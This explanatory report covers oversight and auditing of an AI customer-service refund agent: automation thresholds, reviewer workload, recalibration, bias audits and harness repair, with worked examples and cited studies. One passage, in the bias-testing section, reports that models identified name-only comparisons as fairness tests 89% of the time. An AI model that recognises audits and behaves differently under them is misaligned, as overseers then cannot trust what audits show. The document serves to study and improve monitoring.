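1. Run the workflow on pilot tasks, with a minimum score drawn at random for each.
2. Have experts judge every answer that reaches its minimum score.
3. Test whether each candidate rule's error rate is below the limit, with a correction for testing many rules at once.
4. Among the rules that pass, choose the one that automates the most. If none passes, send every task to a person.

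With a 5% error limit and 90% confidence, the method has at most a 10% chance of choosing a rule that releases answers with an error rate above 5%. This guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, because the expert judgments determine which rules pass. It requires that the models and workflow stay the same and that future tasks resemble the pilot tasks.

Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about financial reports, repeating the selection 30 times for each number of expert judgments. The share of tasks automated rose from 2.50% on average with 1,000 judgments to 24.17% with 5,000, with an error rate of about 1.20%. This increase came almost entirely from the method approving the same rule in more repetitions. The rule required a perfect score within ten rounds and automated 25% of the test questions. With 1,000 judgments, the method approved it in 3 of the 30 repetitions and sent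 everything to people in the other 27. With 5,000, it approved the rule in 29.

Some simpler rules released an answer after three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95. They automated 77% to 87% of tasks, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring consecutive perfect scores kept errors below the limit but automated at most 1.3% of tasks. Operators need expert labels to tell which of these rules is safe, because they can't tell from the scores alone.

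The method needs many judgments, especially when the true error rate is near the limit. In a simulation, Cho and Sun needed 600 judgments when the error rate was 5 percentage points below the limit and 16,300 when it was 1 point below. On a set of difficult financial questions, the method approved nothing under a 5% limit, even with 800 judgments. Under a 10% limit, it approved a rule in 22 of 30 repetitions. The labels in these tests came from the benchmark's answers, corrected after checks against the original reports, and not from a panel of experts, who would disagree more.

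The shop may not have enough evidence to automate, even if its agent is good. It could treat the refunds that people have already reviewed as pilot tasks if the records contain the agent's original proposal and score as well as the final decision.

### Reviewers have limited time

Sending more cases to people can make their reviews worse. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) examined this with 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deleting files. Turan labeled each action safe, in need of approval or forbidden, and a model scored its risk. If reviewers were perfect, the best policy would be to escalate almost everything, because Turan counted a forbidden action that went ahead as 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

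The reviewers were simulated. Each one caught every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Dangerous actions missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
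| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The direction is plausible, since the testers in Anthropic's study also caught fewer dangerous commands as they reviewed more prompts. The shop's best rate is probably much lower than Turan's 64% to 72%, because most refunds are correct, while 83 of the 125 actions in Turan's set were dangerous.

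Many of the actions also have no single correct label. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. This matters less for refunds, where the shop can usually establish who owned the order.

*Queue & AI* (2026) accounts for workload in the formula by adding the cost of making other cases wait to c. If a review takes $4 of staff time and delays other customers at a cost of $2, c is $6 and the threshold for an $80 error falls from 0.95 to 0.925. The shop would then escalate fewer cases on busy days.

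Yu and colleagues show that if the number of reviews is fixed, the shop should review the refunds with the largest expected saving, which is (1 − p) × w − c with a perfect reviewer. Reviewing a $40 refund with p = 0.80 saves an expected $4, and reviewing a $450 refund with p = 0.94 saves an expected $23. The shop should review the $450 refund first, even though the agent is more likely to be right about it.

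### Recalibrating after a change

A reliability table from February would describe the agent as it was before the shop installed its new lookup tool. If the new tool handled shared surnames badly, the agent might still report a confidence of 0.94 even though its accuracy had fallen well below 90%.

*Continual Calibration* (2026) found that further training can make a model's confidence unreliable without lowering its accuracy, so ordinary tests after an update can miss the problem. A system that uses confidence to decide when to ask a person may then start to escalate the wrong cases. The paper recommends keeping a small set of labeled cases and using it to recalculate the thresholds after each update. The evidence comes mainly from classification tasks, which are simpler than an agent's work.

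Rescoring a fixed set of cases also shows whether new scores mean the same as old ones. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises rerunning such a set whenever the provider, model version or settings change, and pausing or going back to the old version if the results are much worse. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the scorer of 48 fixed cases, with the same prompt and thresholds. Under the proposed test, the change was a reason to recalibrate the scores, not a sign that the work being scored had become worse.

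The shop could build its test set from past refunds with confirmed outcomes, including several customers who share a surname. It could then run the new version on these cases without paying any refunds. The set covers only problems the shop already knows about, so the shop still needs random reviews after each change. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* would require a new assessment after any change to the model, the prompt, the checks or the threshold itself.

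Suppose version 4 of R-12 raised the limit from $200 to $300. Refunds between those amounts would become automatic, but the shop would only have outcomes for ones that a person had reviewed. If 99% of those turned out well, part of the credit might belong to the reviewers. To estimate how the agent would have done alone, the shop needs the agent's original proposals.

Evidence also becomes outdated when the shop changes nothing, because customers and fraudsters change their behavior. Deng proves that past reviews can't guarantee anything about current decisions without some assumption about how fast the error rate can change. With no allowance for change, Deng's system approved or blocked 84.4% of the online payments automatically. This fell to 53.0% when the system allowed for the error rate to rise by 0.02 percentage points a day, and to 5.4% at 0.05 points a day. On a synthetic set of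 account applications, similar allowances made almost no difference. Deng could not estimate a realistic allowance from the earlier data, so the operator has to choose one and justify it.

Frequent updates therefore make reviewing more expensive. If the shop needs 2,000 random reviews to be confident in a version of its agent, each new version costs $8,000 to check. Combining several changes in one update could save money, but if the error rate then rose, it would be harder to tell which change was responsible.

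## How do records reveal biased decisions?

A single decision record seldom shows bias. If the shop refuses a refund because the customer has no receipt, the record contains a valid rule and a correct application of it. To find out whether such refusals fall mostly on one group of customers, the shop has to compare many records. It can make three main comparisons between groups:

- The approval rate is the share of requests that end in a refund.
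- The error rate is the share of decisions that turn out to be wrong. The shop should count wrong refusals and wrong payments separately, because wrong refusals harm customers and wrong payments mostly harm the shop.
- The escalation rate is the share of requests that go to a person. Customers in a group with a higher rate wait longer, even if they all get their money in the end.

### A gap that comes from one rule

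Suppose the shop approved 820 of 1,000 requests from group A and 280 of 400 from group B. The approval rates are 82% and 70%, so the impact ratio, which is group B's rate divided by group A's, is 0.70 ÷ 0.82 = 0.85. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline from US employment law, regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group. The rule doesn't cover refunds, but these figures would pass if the shop applied it.

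Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap, though. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, combine the four-fifths rule with a test of statistical significance:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two approval rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of requests, and p is the approval rate for both groups combined, 1,100 ÷ 1,400 = 0.786. This gives z = 0.12 ÷ 0.0243, or about 4.9. If both groups had the same underlying chance of approval, a z of 1.96 or more in either direction would occur about 5% of the time, and a z of 4.9 or more in either direction would occur about once in a million times.

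The impact ratio measures how large a gap is, and z measures how hard the gap is to explain by chance. With a twentieth of the requests (41 of 50 approved in group A and 14 of 20 in group B), the ratio would still be 0.85, but z would be only 1.1. The ratio also looks worse if the shop compares refusal rates (30% for group B and 18% for group A) instead of approval rates. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the four-fifths rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that uses it, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

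The shop's records also say whether each customer had a receipt, which explains the gap.

| Requests approved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| With a receipt | 720 of 800 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Without a receipt | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All | 820 of 1,000 (82%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |

Among customers with a receipt, both groups have the same chance, and the same is true among customers without one. The totals differ because 80% of group A have a receipt and only 50% of group B do. The shop therefore has to ask whether its receipt rule is justified.

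Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question in hiring under US civil rights law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. The shop can similarly check whether a missing receipt suggests that the customer never bought the product. It refused 100 customers without a receipt in each group. Suppose it searches its order database and finds a purchase for 90 of them in each group. The shop then wrongly refused 9% of all group A's requests and 22.5% of group B's, and a database search would be both fairer and more accurate than the receipt rule. If it found purchases for only five in each group, the rule would be much easier to defend.

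Splitting the data can also hide bias. If the shop's staff offered receipts to group A more often, the rates in the table would still match, even though the shop itself had caused the difference in receipts.

### Averages that hide a gap

In the receipt example, the gap appears only in the totals. Bommasani and colleagues found the opposite in real hiring data. They analyzed 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor pymetrics screened all the applications, using algorithms that score applicants on how they play online games. Overall, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

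When each position was tested separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. These positions received 25.9% of the applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the shares were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. If both groups had been recommended at the same rate as the most recommended group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have passed the screen.

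Bana gives an example in Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) of how an average can hide bias. If a model selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, the group's average selection rate can look balanced. The shop should therefore compare groups within each product type, amount range and policy version. The study did not measure how well the games predict job performance, so we can't tell from its ratios alone whether the employers could justify using the games.

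Some patterns appear only when several companies' records are combined. Among people who applied to ten positions, the hiring algorithms rejected 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. An employer that looked only at its own applicants would not notice this pattern.

### Replaying a case with another name

Group comparisons can't easily show whether the agent reacted to the group itself, because the groups may differ in many other ways. A paired test removes those differences. The shop replays a stored request twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B, and changes nothing else. Hiring researchers call this a correspondence audit. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls it the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination, but notes that constructing matched résumés and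 repeating the test after every retraining is expensive. A shop that stores complete inputs already has most of the material for the matched pairs.

Only pairs with two different decisions provide evidence of a gap. If b is the number of pairs in which only the group A version gets a refund, and c is the number in which only the group B version does, McNemar's test calculates:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

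A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the shop replays 1,000 requests and the decisions differ in 50 pairs, 30 in favor of group A and 20 in favor of group B. The gap is one percentage point, and χ² is 9² ÷ 50 = 1.6, so the gap could easily be chance. With 10,000 requests and the same proportions, χ² would be 19.6. A small gap can affect many customers, but the shop needs thousands of replays to detect it.

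The paired test would not detect the problem in the receipt example, because the receipt rule applies regardless of the customer's name. The shop therefore needs group comparisons to find rules with unequal effects, and paired tests to find unequal treatment of otherwise identical cases.

The test also depends on what the shop holds constant. In the $450 refund, the agent searched for an order by surname. If group B has fewer distinct surnames, such searches will return the wrong person's order more often for its members. A replay that reuses the stored lookup result won't show this problem, but the shop can find it by comparing error rates between groups.

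Changing only the name on a résumé may leave other clues to a person's background. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that demographic clues could still be recovered from constructed Australian résumés after the names were removed. The paper adds that recovering a person's background doesn't prove that background affects hiring decisions.

### What tests of language models have found

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models using 6,006 real job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates, identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name, and decided whether to offer each candidate a phone interview.

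The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points. Its answer was yes for only the White name in 953 pairs and for only the Black name in 443. Nine of the 13 newer models favored Black names by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of these gaps were not significant after correcting for testing many models. The other four showed no clear gap. In a similar test for gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points. Ten of 12 newer models favored women, by up to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no clear gap.

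Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias has reversed between generations of models. The evidence for the newer models is strong, but only one model represents the older generation. The differences between models matter more to the shop, because replacing its agent's model could create a gap, remove one or change who benefits.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on 12 invented profiles in each field and asked the models for a score from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was probably no more than half a percentage point either way.

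A null result means little if the test couldn't have detected a bias, so the researchers tested its sensitivity by adding artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. Large gaps of this kind are therefore unlikely, but the test could have missed small ones. The profiles were also few and synthetic, so the result doesn't show that any particular company's agent is unbiased.

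Their experiment also shows how an audit can produce misleading results. When candidates in a ranking differed only by name, the models always ranked them as equal. When asked afterwards in an open question, they described such requests as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. This fell to 2% when the candidates also differed in quality. The shop should therefore replay the two versions separately, among ordinary requests. The candidate listed first also gained 0.11 rank positions, an effect at least comparable to that of any name. If a lookup returns several orders, the shop should therefore keep them in the same sequence in both replays.

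In another part of the study, rewording the instructions first seemed to reverse a contrast between groups. The raw difference was −0.32 points, but it shrank to −0.01 when Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications. The groups had received different applications, much as groups A and B had different numbers of receipts.

Watching what a model does reveals bias better than asking it whether it is biased. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), GPT-4o showed significant bias in one of 12 cases when researchers asked it directly. When agents running on GPT-4o acted as people from different groups, their actions differed significantly in 11 of 12. This measures how the model portrays people, not how it treats them as customers, so the shop shouldn't use it to predict bias in refund decisions.

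Customer service agents may have no information about a customer's race, but they always process the customer's writing. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) separately tests how models respond when a prompt says that a person writes in dialect and when it contains text in the dialect. The paper cites earlier research in which models showed less bias when the prompt named the group. To test its agent, the shop should therefore rewrite the customer's message, not just add a label, and check that the rewrite keeps every fact.

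*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) applies this idea to Amazon's customer service chatbot Rufus. It warns that tests using existing text collections and hypothetical prompts may not reflect real use. The shop can avoid part of this problem by starting from its customers' own messages.

Dialect bias can begin during training, when developers use reward models to score a language model's answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences 4% less on average for African American Language than for White Mainstream English. The shop's replays can show whether the finished agent treats the two dialects differently, though its records can't show what happened in training.

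### Finding the step where bias enters

A gap in final approvals could come from any step between the request and the payment. A decision record stores each step separately, so the shop can check each one for a gap.

| Step | Comparison between groups | Example of a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Data retrieved | Share of lookups that return the right order | Searching by surname |
| Agent's proposal | Decisions in paired replays | The agent responds differently to a dialect |
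| Policy rule | Share of requests that each rule refuses | The receipt rule |
| Choice to escalate | Share escalated among refunds of similar value | Lower confidence scores for messages in dialect |
| Reviewer's override | Share of similar proposals that reviewers change | A reviewer distrusts certain names |

The shop should also keep the text that passes between steps. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) separated language models' résumé summaries into facts and evaluative wording. Differences linked to names came mainly from the evaluative wording, and they carried over into later hiring judgments. If one agent summarizes a complaint and another decides on the refund, a phrase such as "claims to have bought" instead of "bought" could have a similar effect. An investigator who sees only the second agent's input might conclude that the agent was right to treat two cases differently because the cases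 themselves were different.

A later step can also cancel an earlier bias. Suppose the agent proposes refusing 10% of group A's valid requests and 20% of group B's, but reviewers check every proposed refusal and correct all of these mistakes. Both groups end up with the same approval rate, but group B's customers wait for a reviewer twice as often. If the shop later stops the reviews, group B's valid requests will be refused twice as often as group A's. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York City's bias-audit law leaves open whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole process. In this example, an audit would find a gap in approvals only if it covered the agent alone.

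The shop can also run paired tests on reviewers, as long as different people see the two versions. It needs data about customers' groups to investigate any of these steps, but the agent shouldn't receive that data when it decides. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses such data only for the audit. It also recommends sending suspicious decisions to a person, since a faulty detector could otherwise harm the people it is supposed to protect.

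### Missing and guessed group data

Most shops don't know their customers' race, and even employers often don't. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had not reported theirs. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much such gaps could matter. If x people have no recorded group, the true approval rate of a group lies between:

approved ÷ (requests + x) and (approved + x) ÷ (requests + x)

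The lower figure assumes that everyone whose group is unknown belongs to the group being measured and was refused, and the higher figure assumes that they all belong to it and were approved. If the shop had another 100 customers whose group was unknown, group B's approval rate would be between 280 ÷ 500 = 56% and 380 ÷ 500 = 76%. With group A's rate unchanged, the impact ratio could be between 0.68 and 0.93.

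The shop can narrow this range because it knows whether it approved each of those 100 requests. Suppose it approved 70 and refused 30, and everyone belongs to one of the two groups. In the worst case for group B, all 30 refusals went to group B and all 70 approvals went to group A. The approval rates are then 280 ÷ 430 for group B and 890 ÷ 1,070 for group A, and the ratio is 0.78. In the best case, the ratio is 0.94. The range still includes 0.8, so even a small amount of missing data can leave the result uncertain.

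Guessing people's group from their names or addresses fills in missing data but introduces errors. Suppose a program guesses correctly for 80% of the customers in each group, and its mistakes are unrelated to who gets a refund. It would label 880 customers as group A, with 712 approvals, and 520 as group B, with 388 approvals. The apparent approval rates would be 81% and 75%. The gap between the groups would shrink from 12 points to about 6, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.85 to 0.92.

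A program that recognizes only the members of group B with the most distinctive names can also exaggerate the gap for the whole group, because an agent that reacts to names will treat those members worst. Bommasani and colleagues used only self-reported data. They expect this to understate the total harm, because it leaves out affected applicants and positions with too few known cases.

### Unchecked outcomes and chance findings

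Selective labels can distort a comparison of error rates if the shop checks more of one group's refunds. Suppose 4% of refunds in each group are wrong, but reviewers check half of group B's and a tenth of group A's. For every 1,000 refunds in each group, they would find about 20 errors in group B and 4 in group A, so group B would look five times as risky. To avoid this, the shop has to divide the errors found in each group by the number of that group's refunds it checked, and choose which refunds to check at random.

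Wrong refusals are especially easy to miss because a customer who is denied a refund may shop elsewhere instead of complaining. The random checks should therefore cover refusals as well as payments.

Testing many groups, products and rules also produces false alarms. If the shop makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no bias exists, it has a 64% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰). Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged results. The correction reduced the share of positions flagged for Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%, and for Hispanic applicants from 6.1% to 0.8%.

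A correction also makes real gaps harder to detect. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, since a regulator can investigate the employers with the worst figures. The shop could treat uncorrected results as reasons to look at individual records and require stronger evidence before concluding that the agent is biased.

### Conflicting definitions of fairness

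Even with complete data, the shop has to decide what to equalize. Suppose groups A and B each make 1,000 requests, and 900 of A's and 700 of B's are valid. The agent refuses 10% of valid requests and approves 20% of invalid ones in both groups.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 83% | 69% |
| Valid requests refused | 10% | 10% |
| Invalid requests approved | 20% | 20% |
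| Approved requests that were invalid | 2.4% | 8.7% |

The agent is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but unfair if it means equal approval rates. Its approvals are also less reliable for group B. To equalize the approval rates, the shop would have to refuse more valid requests from group A or approve more invalid ones from group B. Better software can't fully resolve this conflict. As long as the groups differ in their share of valid requests and the agent approves some invalid ones, equal error rates will make approvals less reliable for one group.

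For refunds, the share of valid requests refused seems the most useful measure, because it concerns customers who deserved their money. But the result depends on how the shop defines "valid". If only requests with a receipt count as valid, the agent in the receipt example refuses 10% of valid requests in both groups and appears fair. If the shop uses its order database to decide which requests are valid, the same agent refuses a much larger share of group B's valid requests.

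### What mandatory bias audits have found

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known test of whether compulsory audits reveal biased decisions. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a summary by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The audits must report impact ratios by sex and race, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

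Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023, when the law took effect, to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. But many audits were too incomplete for either a good or a bad result to mean much:

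- 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where the number of missing people was known, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all of them belonged to the group in question. Under the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants, the share was 28%.
- Auditors may combine data from several employers. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions.
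- 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applications, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function.
- Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so results for Indigenous applicants were often missing.
- In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify the jobs for which employers used the tool, which rules out the comparison by position that Bommasani and colleagues recommend.

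For tools that give scores, the audits report the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can miss differences elsewhere in the range. Suppose half of each group scores above the median, but an employer interviews only the highest scorers, 20% of group A and 5% of group B. The reported impact ratio would be 1, while the ratio for interviews would be 0.25.

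An audit in this format would also have been of limited use to the shop, because it would have reported a ratio of 0.85 for group B without mentioning receipts. To find the cause, an auditor needs records of individual decisions. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying agents' claims, points out that auditing an opaque hiring tool means reconstructing each candidate's score from logs afterwards.

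Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. That may change, since *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with more money and staff and a focus on algorithmic decisions. Applicants can also sue. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants.

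US federal policy is moving the other way. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November that would rescind parts of the guidelines from January 2027.

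The EEOC (2026) has also proposed to stop requiring employers to file workforce reports. New York's law takes its race and sex categories from one of those reports, so the city may need to define its own. Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect and dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

These changes affect what US employers must do about unequal outcomes, but employers can still measure those outcomes. The National Law Review notes that comparing outcomes between groups is a statistical method, not a legal theory, and that data can also serve as evidence of intentional discrimination. The shop, which the four-fifths rule never covered, can still use its refund records to check whether its receipt rule turns away customers who paid.

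## Do records improve later decisions, and is that a better reason to keep them than compliance?

Records can improve later decisions, but only if somebody uses them to find a fault and then changes something. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-agent systems, concludes that even diagnosed failures rarely lead to changes in how a system works. The shop could find out exactly why it paid $450 on the wrong order and still have the same review screen a year later.

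### From one wrong refund to a better screen

To learn from records, a team samples past decisions, labels them right or wrong, finds a pattern, chooses what to change, tests the change on old cases, releases it, measures again, and repeats the process.

Suppose people approved 2,000 refunds in March, and the shop checks a random 400 of them against its order database. It finds 12 wrong refunds. Eight were for another customer's order, and in all eight the agent had searched by a surname that several customers share.

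The agent searched by a shared surname in 40 of the 400 refund cases in the sample and got 8 of them wrong, or 20%. It got only 4 of the other 360 wrong, or about 1%. The shop needed its records of correct refunds to calculate these rates. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, a page of guidance for companies that run agents, lists logging only errors as a common mistake.

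Next, the shop has to choose what to change.

| Possible change | Effect on the eight refunds | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: refuse if the owner and requester differ | Stops all eight | Also refuses people who return a gift |
| Prompt: tell the agent to compare them | Probably stops some | The model may not always comply |
| Tool: search by customer account | Probably stops most | Finds nothing for gifts or guest orders |
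| Threshold: review refunds below $200 too | None | People had already reviewed all eight |
| Reviewer's screen: show the order number and owner | Lets the reviewer see the mistake | Takes longer to read |

Only one of these changes is to the model's instructions. Jarmak reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and found that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system.

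Before the test, the shop should write down what would count as success. *Trace-to-Architecture* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for every change it makes to an agent. It records which failures should disappear, which successes must be preserved, and what evidence in the log would show that the change took effect. The log evidence matters because results can improve by luck even if a new rule never ran.

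Suppose the shop tests the policy change on its 400 old cases. The rule stops the eight wrong refunds but also refuses six correct ones for gifts, so a person should make this decision. A person already reviews every refund above $200, but the screen doesn't show what they need to know. The shop designs a new screen with the order number, the order's owner and a list of the requester's own orders. The order number alone would not have helped E-07, who had nothing to compare it with.

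The shop mixes the eight wrong refunds and the six gifts into ordinary work for reviewers who haven't seen them. Using the new screen, the reviewers catch seven of the eight wrong refunds and approve all six gifts. The shop then releases the screen and takes another random sample of 400 approved refunds. It contains one wrong-order refund, down from eight. If the screen had made no difference, a result at least this good would occur about 2% of the time.

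That figure is slightly too favorable, because the shop chose this problem for looking bad in March, which may have been an unusually bad month. A fairer test would give the new screen to half the reviewers and compare the two halves over the same weeks.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) divides this work into a fast loop and a slow one. In the fast loop, a test flags a failure, such as a skipped address check, and the team fixes the part of the prompt that caused it and reruns the test. In the slow loop, figures from live use reveal problems the tests missed, such as lower satisfaction among one group of customers.

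### Tests of repairs based on failed runs

Researchers have automated much of this loop by having a model read the records of failed runs and edit the harness, which here includes the agent's prompts, memory, tool descriptions and checks. The agent's model stays the same.

*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessFix, a system that traces each failure to a step and to the part of the harness responsible. It groups similar failures and limits each repair to certain files and kinds of change. It rejects a repair that breaks too many tasks the agent previously solved. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent running on GPT-5 mini completed. None of these tasks was used in the repairs.

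| Version | Research questions | Software repair | Tasks across apps | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 43.3% | 45.3% | 36.7% | 17.6% |
| Repairs to prompts only | 50.6% | 48.3% | 37.4% | 18.6% |
| Repairs without diagnosis | 51.1% | 50.7% | 38.1% | 21.6% |
| No check for newly broken tasks | 55.6% | 53.3% | 39.3% | 24.5% |
| Full method | 61.7% | 57.3% | 43.0% | 26.5% |

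Diagnosis accounts for a large part of the gain on all four sets of tasks. Changing only the prompts achieved less than half of the gain on each set, which suggests that telling the shop's agent to be careful with surnames would not be enough. The repaired harness for research questions also improved four other models' results by 5.5 to 9.5 percentage points, so the repairs were not just workarounds for GPT-5 mini. The test sets were small, with 34 to 100 tasks each.

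The system in *Trace-to-Architecture* had the highest average score with all three models tested, in simulated household tasks, science experiments and work across apps. It beat the best of six alternatives by 6.2 to 30.3 points, and the weakest model gained the most.

Another experiment in that paper tested whether better records are enough. In the science tasks, an existing method for improving harnesses did no better when it started with extra record-keeping and support functions. When the researchers then gave it new instructions to group the failures, diagnose them and set acceptance conditions in advance, its average score rose by 21.6 points, and all three runs with the new instructions beat all three without them. This suggests that an operator with adequate records may gain more from a better method of using them than from recording more. It doesn't show that records are unimportant,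 because every version had basic records of what the agent did.

Fixing one problem can also reveal the next. The smallest model initially failed 384 of the app tasks because it couldn't generate or run its calls to the apps properly. With the final harness, it solved 216 of these tasks and still had the original problem in 18. In the other 150, it got further but made a mistake in the content, such as choosing the wrong item.

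### Tests that found no lasting gain

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that many reported gains come from extra attempts or from testing on the same tasks that guided the changes. They used an existing method to revise a harness on 45 command-line tasks, chose the version that did best on another 10, and tested it on 34 new ones. Three models completed an average of 63.2% of the new tasks, the same as before the revisions.

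Learning was even less successful without an outside signal of whether the agent had succeeded. Revising the harness lowered the average score from 68.2% to 67.4%, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Letting the models make five attempts and pick the best one raised the average to 72.3%. The shop would be in a similar position if its agent had to learn from refund records that don't show which refunds were wrong.

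HarnessFix did improve results on new command-line tasks, but its agent started at 17.6%, so it had more room to improve. The gain also amounted to only about three more of the 34 test tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that when a strong agent already solves most tasks, the remaining failures may come from the model's reasoning, which a better harness can't fix. They found large gains in difficult games, where Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. But the model adapted its harness to each game separately, so this doesn't show that lessons from one task help with another. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which gains shrank markedly or disappeared on new tasks.

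The benefit also depends on the agent's model. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mid-range model Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points on software tasks, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. The weak model often failed to load the new guidance, and the strong one probably had less left to learn. It mattered much less which model wrote the updates, as the best and worst differed by at most 3.1 points. A shop with a strong model should therefore expect modest gains from new instructions. A better model might search by account instead of surname, but it wouldn't fix the reviewer's screen.

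### Accounts from companies

The closest published case to the shop's is from Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. Its customer service agent handles refunds, missing items and late orders in seven regions. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta trained its own smaller model to replace GPT-5.4, using the new model's own failures over five rounds.

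An outside model inspects the conversations without knowing which version of the agent produced them, and an independent reviewer challenges its findings. The model inspects the most suspicious cases, along with borderline ones and some that look harmless, to find new kinds of failure. The system then sorts confirmed failures by cause. Only the agent's own errors are used in training, while faults in policies or tools go to the people who maintain them. Each decision is judged against the policy in force at the time, so the record must identify the policy version.

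| Measure | First version | After five rounds | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a confirmed failure | 6.42% | 1.97% | 4.60% |
| Simulated cases passed | 93.0% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| Customer satisfaction, compared with GPT-5.4 in the same weeks | 4.6 points lower | 1.7 points higher | – |

The first two rows come from the same 559 simulated cases. Keeta also used these results to help decide which versions to release, so they may somewhat overstate performance, and nobody has measured how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones. The satisfaction figures are better evidence because both models served real customers at the same time. The final lead of 1.7 points could easily be chance, so the new model matched GPT-5.4 but did not clearly beat it. Using the new model for all customers would cut the cost per service order by 70.5%.

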